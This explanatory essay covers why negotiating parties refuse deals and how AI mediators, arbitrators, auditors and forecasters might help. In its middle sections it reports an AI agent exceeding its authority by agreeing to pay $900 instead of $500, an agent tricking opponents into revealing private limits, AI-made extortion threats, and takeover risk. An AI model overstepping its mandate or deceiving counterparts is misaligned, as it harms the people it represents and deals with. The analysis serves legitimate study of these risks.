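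**A commitment problem.** Highland must open the gates in May, and Delta will pay in October. If Highland's president sees a 70% chance that Delta will pay, the promise is worth $35 million to him, less than the electricity he would give up. He needs to be at least 80% sure. Delta could solve this by depositing the money with a bank that both countries trust before the gates open. A river gauge might reassure Delta that the water is coming, but it would not make him any surer of being paid.

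The problem would be harder to solve if Highland were about to build a second dam that would let it hold back most of the river. Delta might then refuse any deal that left the second dam in Highland's sole control, because Highland could not credibly promise not to use its new power later. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that look quite different. A deposit covering one season would do little here. Delta would need something like joint control of the second dam, slower construction or a powerful outside guarantor.

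**False beliefs.** The president may think that releasing the water will cost $70 million because an aide gave him a worst-case figure and nobody corrected it. Delta cannot pay that much and still gain, so he believes there is no bargaining range. He needs a better estimate from somebody he will believe.

**Personal gain.** Suppose the president and his family receive 1% of whatever Delta pays the treasury, but their shares in the power company earn them 2% of its revenue. The deal would bring them $0.5 million and cost them $0.8 million. For them to break even, Delta would have to pay $80 million, which is more than the water is worth to it. Jackson and Morelli call this kind of mismatch *political bias*, and measure it by comparing a leader's share of the gains from war with his share of what the country risks. They found that some payment between the countries will always prevent war if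 neither leader is biased and the countries can enforce a treaty, but that no payment will if the bias is strong enough. Highland would benefit from a parliament that can approve the sale without the president, or a rule that makes him give up his shares.

**Values.** Finally, the president and most of his citizens may understand the figures but feel that a country should not sell its river. Delta might then do better to propose something other than a sale, such as a river commission with Highland as an equal partner, along with electricity from Delta in dry years. A citizens' panel could test whether Highland's people feel as strongly as their president says. If they do, their refusal to sell may not be a problem that needs fixing.

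| Cause of refusal | What would ease it | Work that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Evidence that the other side could not fake | Coordination tools |
| Commitment problem | Deposits, inspections, guarantors, slower shifts in power | Coordination tools, and outsiders willing to enforce the deal |
| False beliefs | An estimate from a source the leader trusts | Work on judgment |
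| Personal gain | Disclosure, or approval by people who do not share the gain | Institutional checks |
| Values | A different kind of deal, or a fuller hearing of what citizens want | Coordination tools that search for new terms; public deliberation |

All five would lower *w*, but better judgment at the top would directly address only false beliefs. A low *w* alone is therefore not a reason to favor work on leaders over coordination tools, and it could even be a reason to favor the tools if most refusals come from hidden information or distrust. The example also leaves out a cause that requires at least three parties. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, point out that for every possible agreement, there may be some group of states or domestic factions able to derail it. This could matter a good deal in the Nile basin, which has 11 countries.

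### Signs that separate the causes

Santos and Hani describe four signs that an economic constraint binds, and each has a counterpart in bargaining. One is that easing the constraint produces a change. If Highland's president refuses $50 million on credit but accepts it once the money is in the bank, distrust very probably caused the refusal. This is the most reliable sign, at least when the refusal ends. If the refusal continues, the result is harder to interpret, because the guarantee may have been too weak or covered the wrong risk. For example, a deposit for one dry year does not address Delta's fear of a second dam.

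Studies of real river treaties give some support to the idea that guarantees work. In *Weathering climate change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) studied river treaties from 1950 to 2000. They found that water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict between signatories, but that treaties with stronger institutions offset this risk. The institutional features they considered were joint monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution procedures, and the delegation of authority to intergovernmental bodies. *The Effectiveness of Treaty Design in Addressing Water Disputes* compared similar features and found that information exchange and enforcement did the most to keep disputes peaceful and help talks succeed.

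These findings are consistent with distrust and hidden information causing many refusals, but they don't establish it. Governments that already get along may be more likely to sign strong treaties. Treaties also seem to do less to limit dam building than to limit fighting. Resources' *Exporting the Cost of Dams*, an analysis of 382 river basins and 4,696 dams, found that dams are more likely on rivers that cross borders, where neighbors bear some of the harm. It found only weak evidence that treaties have any effect.

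Another of Santos and Hani's signs is that people try to get around the constraint. A firm that cannot hire skilled workers may train its own. Similarly, parties that distrust each other look for deposits, hostages and outside guarantors, and parties unsure of each other's limits commission surveys. This sign is more reliable when a party has to give something up for the workaround. Delta gives up little by demanding guarantees, so the demand may be an excuse, but if Delta pays for the gauges itself, its doubts about the flow are probably real. For the same reason, what each side will give up to ease an obstacle is better evidence than what it complains about. This corresponds to Santos and Hani's sign of a high price.

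The last sign comes from comparing activities that depend on the scarce factor with those that don't. Santos and Hani call this "camels and hippos", presumably because animals that need little water do better in a desert. If Highland and Delta trade goods for cash but never on credit, they lack trust. If they trade on credit in everything except water, the obstacle is more likely to be what the river means to Highland or who profits from it. The comparison is fairly informative, but it requires countries that deal with each other often, since rivals with little history of agreements offer few cases to compare.

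How long a refusal lasts can also help show its cause. Jackson and Morelli point out that when states fight because they misjudge each other's strength, the fighting soon reveals who is stronger, and they can settle. But when neither side can trust an agreement, a war can go on until one of them wins or the losses become unbearable. Powell makes a similar point about civil wars. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's abilities well.

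By this test, ignorance of the other side looks like a poor explanation for the Nile dispute. According to Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026), 15 years of talks have failed despite a joint technical committee and interventions by Washington, the United Nations and the African Union. But the test is weaker for negotiations than for wars, because armies learn about each other by fighting, while negotiators can spend decades hiding how far they would compromise, with little harm to themselves. A severe drought would reveal more about how far each side would go than another meeting.

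If a refusal hardens as the parties learn more, that is strong evidence that private information isn't its main cause. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they were facing someone they were unwilling to satisfy, so they stopped conceding, which brought war closer. Hardening doesn't show whether the refusal comes from distrust or values, and it can also happen when a prejudiced leader reads every new fact as proof of what he already believed.

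A change of leader can help isolate personal motives. If Highland's next president signs the deal the previous one refused, on the same evidence, the previous one probably had a private stake or misconception. Outsiders should not rely on this too heavily, since a new president usually brings new advisers and different supporters, and often takes office after an election that changed other things too.

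Raising the offer is a poor test. Suppose Delta increases its bid from $50 million to $58 million. The president who sees a 70% chance of payment now values the promise at $40.6 million, just above his cost, and accepts. He seems to have been haggling over the price, but he was worried about whether he would be paid. The president who was haggling still refuses, because he expects to gain $27.5 million by holding out, compared with a certain $18 million if he accepts. The presidents with false beliefs, a stake in the power company or an objection to selling the river also still refuse.

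The least reliable evidence is the reason a leader gives in public. In their survey, Jackson and Morelli warn against taking even religious language at face value. A leader who truly believes he is carrying out a divine command may be impossible to bargain with, but many who talked that way turned out to have ordinary motives as well. The Thirty Years' War had a strong religious element, yet its factions also wanted territory, autonomy and peace, and in 1648 they reached a complicated settlement that held.

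The same caution applies to Ethiopia's appeals to sovereignty and to Egypt's demand for guarantees. After fifteen years of mediation, the two sides probably need more than someone to draft terms, but it is much less clear why they find the terms unacceptable. Mediators could learn more by offering Ethiopia a drought rule with a firm guarantee that nobody could use it to enforce the 1959 shares or block Ethiopia's later dams. If Ethiopia signed, distrust would be the likely cause of its earlier refusals. If it still refused, national pride or domestic politics would become more plausible causes, though Ethiopia might also doubt the guarantor.

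## What AI that negotiates and verifies can add

A drought rule that Egypt and Ethiopia could both accept would need someone to find the terms, someone to rule on alleged breaches and someone to check the flow of water. Proponents of coordination tools think AI could do all three jobs faster and more cheaply than diplomats, judges and inspectors. They also hope it could handle secrets that no government would show to a person. Even if AI can do all this, leaders would still have to authorize something with each tool.

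### A mediator, an arbitrator and an auditor

Suppose two AI companies are considering a joint slowdown. Each gives its internal documents to an AI delegate, which asks the company's leaders about anything the documents leave unclear, such as how much of a lead they would give up for more safety testing. The delegates then talk to a neutral AI mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator hears each side in confidence and proposes terms that both should like. The delegates bargain over the details, consult their leaders on important matters they cannot judge, and return with a draft agreement and an account of what it would take to get more.

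AI negotiators ease the problems of private information and of finding good terms when there are many issues. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes an AI-mediated negotiation among Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories. No laboratory wants the others to know how far it has progressed or what terms it would accept, and talks that leaked this information and then failed might be worse than no talks. Each would therefore send the mediator an encrypted message, and the mediator would run on secure hardware that can prove which code it is running. The leaders still have to tell their own delegate what they would really accept and sign any agreement.

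Arbitration matters once there is a contract. Suppose Delta, the downstream country in the dam example, has deposited its $50 million, Highland has opened its gates, and Delta complains that a tenth of the water never came. An AI arbitrator would have read the contract before anyone signed it and asked both countries to confirm its interpretation. After the complaint, it collects the gauge records and messages, interviews both sides, builds the best case for each, and gives a ruling with written reasons. The bank releases the deposit as the ruling directs. The loser can pay a small fee to submit more evidence, or a larger one to bring in a human reviewer.

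An arbitrator backed by deposits eases the commitment problem, especially for deals too small to justify a lawsuit. Each principal must agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's rulings, including unwelcome ones, and put something valuable out of reach until the deal is done. For most contracts, a court can enforce the rulings. Between states, the deposit may be the only enforcement. If it is $50 million, a government that would gain more than that by breaking its word can ignore the ruling and still come out ahead.

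The third tool is a confidential auditor. If a company promises not to train a model above a certain size, its rival will want to check, but the company will not want the rival reading its files. The two agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor to answer them. The auditor goes through the company's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both companies a report that answers the questions, describes how good its access was, and states whether anyone seemed to be misleading it. The auditor's operator deletes the data.

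Such an auditor would make verification easier, and it might also persuade a government that refuses inspectors because they would see too much. The side being inspected must still open its files, and the other side must decide beforehand what it will do if the report is bad or inconclusive.

Proponents consider this the hardest of the three to build. Generative AI makes plausible records easy to fabricate, so an auditor that reads only what the company hands over could certify false records. They would let the auditor investigate by asking follow-up questions and perhaps using cameras on robots, because a fake environment that holds up under probing is much harder to produce than a fake document. Protecting the data is a separate problem. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a program document from a British research funding agency, methods for computing on encrypted data are improving quickly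 but are not yet practical for many uses. The main alternative is secure hardware, but both sides would have to trust its manufacturer.

### A limit on every bargaining rule

Even excellent delegates and a perfectly discreet mediator would miss some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent of each other, and each could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. They proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

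- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Real negotiators bluff, but dropping the honesty condition would not make any new outcomes possible. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the deal that the bluffing would have produced. Every equilibrium of every bargaining game therefore has an honest version with the same outcome. Because of this result, which economists call the *revelation principle*, a proof about honest procedures covers them all.

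The boat sale shows how the conditions conflict. A mediator can remove the buyer's reason to lie by charging him the seller's limit of $60,000, which does not depend on what the buyer reports. By the same reasoning, it pays the seller the buyer's limit of $80,000. Both now tell the truth and the boat is sold, but the mediator is $20,000 short, which is the entire gain from the sale. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this trade-off in one well-known family of procedures, which keep honesty and efficiency but run a deficit that somebody has to cover.

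The standard example measures the loss. Let both values be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let *g* be the buyer's value minus the seller's. For positive *g*, the probability density is 1 − *g*, since small gaps can arise in more ways than large ones. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best achievable procedure trades only when the gap is at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, or about 84% of the full gain. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) reports the same figure. Seven in every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

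A simple game achieves this best result. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the boat's owner and her buyer each think the other's limit could be anything from $0 to $100,000. In equilibrium, she asks for two-thirds of her limit plus $25,000, and he offers two-thirds of his plus about $8,300. If her limit is $60,000 and his is $80,000, she asks for $65,000 and he offers about $61,700, so they do not trade and lose the $20,000 they could have gained between them. Even so, no other rules would do better on average for people in their position.

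More capable AI does not recover the missing 16%, because the calculation already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. An AI that faithfully represents one side exaggerates for the same reason that side would. Keeping the seller's answer confidential doesn't help either, because she worries that the mediator will use it to set the price, which it can do without telling anyone. Less capable agents may fall short of even this limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents left some gains unrealized.

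With other distributions of values, the best procedure can lose more, but it always captures at least half of the possible gain. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, along with the fact that no higher guarantee holds in general.

### Changing the situation

Because the limit comes from the situation, overcoming it means changing the situation. The theorem applies when the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a deal is worth making. If everyone knows that the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any fixed price between the two works. Rivals who all know that an unrestrained race would ruin them may be in this position for some agreement, though they could still fight over which one. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to expect failure when the danger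 is obvious and shared, but it matters more when the parties disagree about whether there is a danger at all.

A second condition is that neither side can prove its value, and AI might help a good deal here. The auditor described above could examine a seller's accounts and certify the lowest price she can accept, much as a trusted survey of Delta's farms would have ended Highland's holdout. A seller with a low limit would prefer no inspection, but if everyone with a high limit accepts one, refusing reveals that her limit is low. This works for costs that appear in records, but no accounts would show the price at which a president would let foreigners share control of his river.

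Schottmüller examined a stranger remedy, giving the parties less information about their own values. Suppose the buyer learns only whether his value is above 1/3 and the seller only whether hers is below 2/3, and they trade at 1/2 if both answers are yes. The expected gain rises to 4/27, about 89% of the maximum, because people with cruder information have less to conceal. Slightly finer categories raise it to about 97.5%. An AI adviser could in principle give its principal a deliberately vague valuation, but the principal would have to agree to know less and would occasionally make a bad trade. Related work that Schottmüller reviews found that a mediator can reach full efficiency by going back and forth between two parties who do not yet know their own values, telling each a little more at every visit.

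The loss can also disappear if the two values are correlated, since a mediator can then check each report against the other. Such correlation may be common among AI developers, whose estimates of the danger depend on the same facts. Dividing ownership more evenly at the start can also help, because a partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate the price. Joint control of a dam would have some of this advantage.

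Another solution works in markets with many buyers and sellers, where one known procedure gives up at most one trade, between parties who were nearly indifferent to it. But there is no large market in arms treaties between superpowers. An outsider could also pay the difference. In the uniform example, the required subsidy is 1/6, as much as the two parties' whole expected gain, so nobody would pay it just to get a boat sold. Neighbors who would suffer from a war might think a subsidy worth paying to prevent it.

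### What people do when AI can bargain for them

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people use AI help in a trading game. They put 243 people into groups of three and gave each player colored chips and a private value for each color. Each game lasted nine turns. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined.

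Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An *advisor* recommended a move, a *coach* commented on the player's own plan, and a *delegate* made a move that the player could not veto. Players could play without the help on any turn. Afterward, they said which kind they would want in another game.

| Help available | Share of the maximum group gain | Players who would choose it |
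|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21.4% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19.3% |

Groups with delegates did best, yet more than twice as many players wanted the advisor. The researchers attribute the delegate groups' better results to the lack of human editing. Without AI help, people tended to offer cautious one-for-one chip swaps. Delegates proposed larger, more lopsided trades that benefited both sides, while players with an advisor often changed or ignored such suggestions. Players who never let the delegate make an offer also seemed to gain when others in their group did, because they received better offers. The researchers estimate that this spillover made up about half of the total benefit.

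These results are only suggestive. The advantage of delegates over no help has a *p*-value of 0.03 before correction for testing three kinds of help and 0.10 after it, and the evidence for the spillover is weaker still. The figure for unaided players comes from 72 people in an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to get help or go without. The preference for advisors is much clearer statistically, but it may not reflect a strong desire for control, because the researchers deliberately did not tell players that the AI bargained better than people do.

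Participants in other experiments showed similar reluctance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews games in which a group must contribute enough to avert a loss and players can let an agent decide for them. Individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterward that they would rather play for themselves.

People can also get worse deals simply because an AI represents them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Opponents left them out slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join.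 Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made almost no difference.

When all three players carried the AI label, they earned nearly as much as players in all-human groups. The penalty may therefore fall mainly on early adopters, which would slow adoption. Another worry is that a provably honest delegate would lose to a human who exaggerates. Proponents reply that an honest delegate can still withhold its principal's limit, and that a system that bargains thousands of times can earn a reputation that no individual could.

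### Agents against agents

The largest test of AI agents bargaining with each other is a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held in February 2025. Entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent then negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations in total. The chair sale was only about price. In the rental and the job offer, both sides could also gain if each gave way on an issue the other cared about.

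Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, rated each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents got less than cold ones from the deals they reached, but they reached more deals, which left them with more points overall in scenarios with several issues. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. One entrant's agent, told to be ruthless and care only about winning, claimed little because its opponents often walked away. The overall winner carefully worked out its goals, limits and possible concessions before each negotiation and reached agreement 81% of the time.

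Another agent did very well on price by tricking its opponents into disclosing their private limits. This is a serious problem for the mediator scheme, in which each principal confides its real limit to a delegate, because a principal whose delegate leaks that limit is worse off than one with no delegate. The agents in this competition all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Newer models should be harder to fool, but the people trying to fool them will have newer models too.

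In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real possessions. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for a week with a budget of $100 per person, and no human approved the deals. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, and one agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees then exchanged the goods.

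In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, and 11 of them preferred what the weaker one got them. If governments were equally bad at noticing worse deals, a country with inferior AI could accept poor treaties without realizing it. A country that suspected this might refuse to let its AI negotiate at all.

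Some agents also exceed their authority. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on a phone agreed to pay $900. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that a company can use the same agent with thousands of suppliers, which multiplies such errors as well as gains. Requiring a person to approve the final deal would have caught the phone purchase, but it would also bring back the delay and second-guessing that seem to have held back the players with advisors.

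### What small stakes leave out

We can learn little from these experiments about a president who refuses a treaty. In the chip game, the researchers assigned each player's values, so nobody could object on principle to giving up red chips. The software completed each trade as soon as the players agreed, so nobody could cheat. No player answered to citizens who would bear the consequences, and the stakes were small, with an average bonus of $4.50. Of the three factors in the earlier model, the experiments measure *d*, how well people and AI find terms. Their rules guarantee verification and leave little reason to refuse a profitable deal.

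They are more informative about uptake, but it is hard to know whether higher stakes would raise or lower it. People who hesitate to let AI trade chips may hesitate far more to let it negotiate over missiles. But leaders already delegate to ambassadors, and would have months and a large staff to test an AI negotiator before relying on it.

The lesson about warmth may not carry over either. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Many international disputes are unequal in this way.

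### Threats and early commitments

The experiments also gave agents no way to bind themselves before talks began. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining mostly covers cases where they can. Each AI first chooses a *program*, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if they reach no deal. The program can respond to the other side's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. The bargaining itself starts once each AI knows which program the other has committed to.

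Suppose Bob has meanwhile committed to demanding 70%. Alice's half and Bob's 70% add up to more than the whole, so they fight. Each learned of the other's commitment too late to back down, though both may be highly intelligent and neither is hiding anything by this stage. An AI may even avoid learning sooner. If Alice has not yet made her preferred program credible, she might stop listening to Bob so that he gains nothing by committing first. If Bob does the same, both commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

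Credible commitments can also make extortion profitable. A group might threaten to do $100 million of damage to a company unless it receives $40 million, when carrying out the threat would cost the group $10 million. The company may doubt that the group would spend $10 million just for spite if refused. An AI that can prove it will carry out the threat removes that doubt. The company could provably commit never to pay, and if the group learns of this before it commits to the threat, it has no reason to threaten the company. If each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the group does the damage and receives nothing.

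DiGiovanni counts *safe Pareto improvements* among the most promising remedies. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave neither worse off than under the original approach, whatever that was. One version is a *surrogate goal*. The company trains its AI to treat the loss of some worthless token exactly as seriously as $100 million of damage. If threatening the token works just as well, the group can do that instead, and if the bargaining fails, only the token is lost. This works only if the group can verify the change and is willing to go along with it.

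Such remedies have to be in place before the AI systems make commitments that rule them out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes plans to test when current models endorse actions that would unwisely close off these remedies. Before talks start, principals also need to decide what their AI may promise or threaten. Requiring a human signature for every irrevocable commitment would prevent many premature ones, but it would also slow down honest promises. Leaders who make reckless threats themselves would presumably also sign reckless threats proposed by their AI.

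### Misuse and "defense-favoured" designs

A tool that helps rivals reach agreements can also help them make deals that harm everyone else. Two AI companies could use a confidential mediator to agree to slow down development or to fix prices, and outsiders might be unable to tell which. Coup plotters have trouble finding allies because anyone they approach might expose them. A system that reveals an interest only when it is mutual would reduce that risk.

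Proponents of the tools take this concern seriously, but reply that better coordination would also help the public, legislators and honest officials organize against a cartel or a coup. Small groups with clear interests already find each other fairly easily, so large, scattered groups may have more to gain. That reply depends on who gets good tools first, and the unnoticed disadvantage in Project Deal is not encouraging. Proponents also argue that somebody will build these tools anyway, and that careful people who start early can influence which versions spread. This is plausible for commercial negotiation but less convincing for the most secretive tools, because an early demonstration might attract people who would misuse them.

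Running every tool on the same AI model creates another danger. If that model handles some kinds of conflict badly, or slightly favors one type of party, the delegates, the mediator and the arbitrator would all make the same mistake, and appealing from one to another would not correct it. A hidden flaw or a successful attack could also give someone influence over thousands of agreements at once. Proponents suggest running several models in parallel, including older and cheaper ones, and having people investigate where they disagree. This should catch many errors, but not those that all the models learned from similar training data.

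Because of these risks, some proponents call for "defense-favoured" coordination tools instead of faster progress on all of them. They want builders to choose designs that are much more useful for legitimate agreements than for conspiracies. Open group facilitation, widely available software for finding loopholes in an organization's rules, and some kinds of AI oversight of public bodies seem fairly safe to them. Confidential tools need more care. For instance, a mediator might keep each company's limits secret but publish the agreement, which would allow a safety pact but expose a price-fixing deal. The proponents admit that they don't yet know which designs are best, and that nobody has convincingly shown which would do more good than harm.

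The case for caution also supports funding selectively. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, as MIT Sloan notes, and companies have a strong incentive to pay for better ones. Confidential monitoring needs a large investment before it earns anything, and much of its benefit would go to people who never pay for it. Diplomats will probably adopt all these tools more slowly than businesses will. An extra researcher is therefore likely to make much more difference by working on an AI auditor that two hostile governments could trust than by working on another agent that negotiates prices.

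## Whether better judgment makes leaders more willing to settle

Two governments may have an AI auditor that both trust and still make no agreement, because neither thinks the danger is great enough to slow down for. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about the transition to advanced AI, has argued that mistakes of this kind account for most of the risk of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. He called them "unforced errors" in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). The vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, he wrote, but many of them underestimate the risk. If he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his own probability of takeover would more than halve. (People are *well calibrated* if the things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time.)

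### The argument from unforced errors

The argument has four premises:

1. Almost nobody with power wants AI to take over.
2. Many powerful people underestimate how likely it is.
3. If they saw the risk accurately, they would act in time to reduce it.
4. Work that starts now can make their beliefs more accurate by the time they face the important decisions.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 assumes that the risk is substantial, since leaders who correctly believed the risk was tiny would have no reason to slow down.

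Premise 3 is harder to defend. Finnveden expected a state that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop races among its own companies. He was less sure how rival states would end a race with each other, but fairly optimistic that they would if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. He also worried about races in which the participants think losing to a rival would be about as bad as takeover. A leader who believes this and races despite knowing the odds isn't making an unforced error.

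For premise 4, Finnveden argued that good and bad beliefs both tend to reinforce themselves. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but people who are confused enough can't tell which methods to trust. Good advice could also arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform, because AI companies might use their best models almost entirely for technical research and leave forecasting and strategy until later.

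The phrase "more than halve" is one person's judgment about the difference between two kinds of future, not about the effect of a project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of takeover is 20% overall but 8% if leaders' beliefs are accurate, and that there is a 10% chance they will be. The risk when leaders' beliefs are inaccurate is then about 21%, and a project that raises the chance of accurate beliefs from 10% to 11% lowers the overall risk by about 0.13 percentage points. That would be a large effect for one project, but far less than half the risk. Even this may be an overestimate, because futures with well-informed leaders probably also have better institutions, which correcting beliefs alone would not create.

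Finnveden had made a similar case a few months earlier. In *Project ideas* (2024), he wrote that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from future people underestimating real dangers, so excellent and trusted advice on those dangers would significantly reduce that risk. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* similarly expresses hope that AI can keep key decision-makers from making catastrophic errors because of poor information or understanding. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools for finding out what is true. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where nobody can easily check.

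### When beliefs decide whether a deal exists

Premise 3 says that accurate beliefs would change what leaders do. For a deal between rivals, a little arithmetic shows when that is likely.

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it expects to gain 0.6 from fighting and won't accept a smaller share. B thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it demands at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

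They can't both be right, because their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.3. If both accept odds of 0.6 and 0.4, A will settle for 0.5 and B for 0.3, which leaves a bargaining range of 0.2. In general, the range is the total cost of fighting minus the amount by which the two estimates exceed 1 when added together. A little optimism therefore doesn't rule out a deal. If each leader estimates a 55% chance of winning, the range is still 0.1.

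Suppose that conceding would also mean a loss of 0.25 for A's leader, in pride or in his hold on office. Even with the shared odds, A needs 0.75 and B needs 0.3, so the range closes again. Better information has still narrowed the gap between the two sides, from 0.35 under their original beliefs to 0.05. A face-saving gesture worth 0.1 to A's leader would now be enough if B lost nothing by it, whereas before it would have been too small.

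Information that reaches only one side can make a deal impossible. Suppose A and B each start with a 0.5 chance of winning and demand 0.4 of what is at stake, which leaves 0.2 to spare. A then privately learns that its real chance is 0.75 and raises its demand to 0.65. B still demands 0.4, so the demands add up to 1.05, more than there is to divide. If B learned the same thing, its demand would fall to 0.15 and a deal would be possible again.

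| Beliefs | A's minimum | B's minimum | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A expects 0.7, B expects 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None (0.10 apart) |
| Both accept 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same, but conceding costs A 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | None (0.05 apart) |
| Both expect 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A privately learns 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | None (0.05 apart) |
| B learns it too | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

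B might do better by taking A's new forecast into account. Suppose B knows that the forecast put A's chance at either 0.75 or 0.25, each equally likely, but doesn't know which. If B offers A 0.65, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.35. If B offers only 0.15, A accepts if the forecast was 0.25, and B keeps 0.85. If the forecast was 0.75, they fight, and B can expect 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. The low offer gives B 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.35, so B makes it. They then fight half the time, though they had no need to fight when neither side had the forecast.

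A could tell B about the forecast, but B would want proof, and the proof might be a weapon that A wants to keep secret. The confidential auditor described earlier could help. Better judgment on one side may therefore make coordination tools more necessary.

Finnveden's argument is mainly about a different belief, the chance of a disaster that would ruin both sides. Go back to the overconfident pair, with 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose they both accept that fighting carries a probability *d* of leaving nobody with the prize. A's minimum becomes 0.7(1 − *d*) − 0.1, and B's becomes 0.6(1 − *d*) − 0.1. A deal exists when

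1.3(1 − *d*) − 0.2 < 1

which is true for any *d* above about 7.7%. At Finnveden's 20%, the range is 0.16, though neither leader has become any more modest about winning. If conceding costs A's leader 0.25, *d* has to exceed about 27%. These figures assume that a deal removes the danger and that leaders think disaster is no worse than losing. If they think it is worse, a smaller risk is enough.

Better judgment helps even if only one side sees the danger. If A believes the risk is 20% and B believes there is none, A's minimum falls to 0.46 while B's stays at 0.5, which leaves a range of possible deals 0.04 wide. A gets less than half because of its better judgment. This makes work on leaders' beliefs about shared dangers more promising than work on their beliefs about who is stronger, at least where both sides can trust a deal to hold.

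### How accurate AI forecasts are

AI can improve leaders' beliefs only if its own forecasts are good, and they have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at predicting events. In 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The best system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

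A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and AI the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

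Leaders often want to know what a policy would do, which is harder to forecast than whether an event will happen. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, tested AI models on this kind of question in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). The models received the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and had to predict the results. They had no web access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

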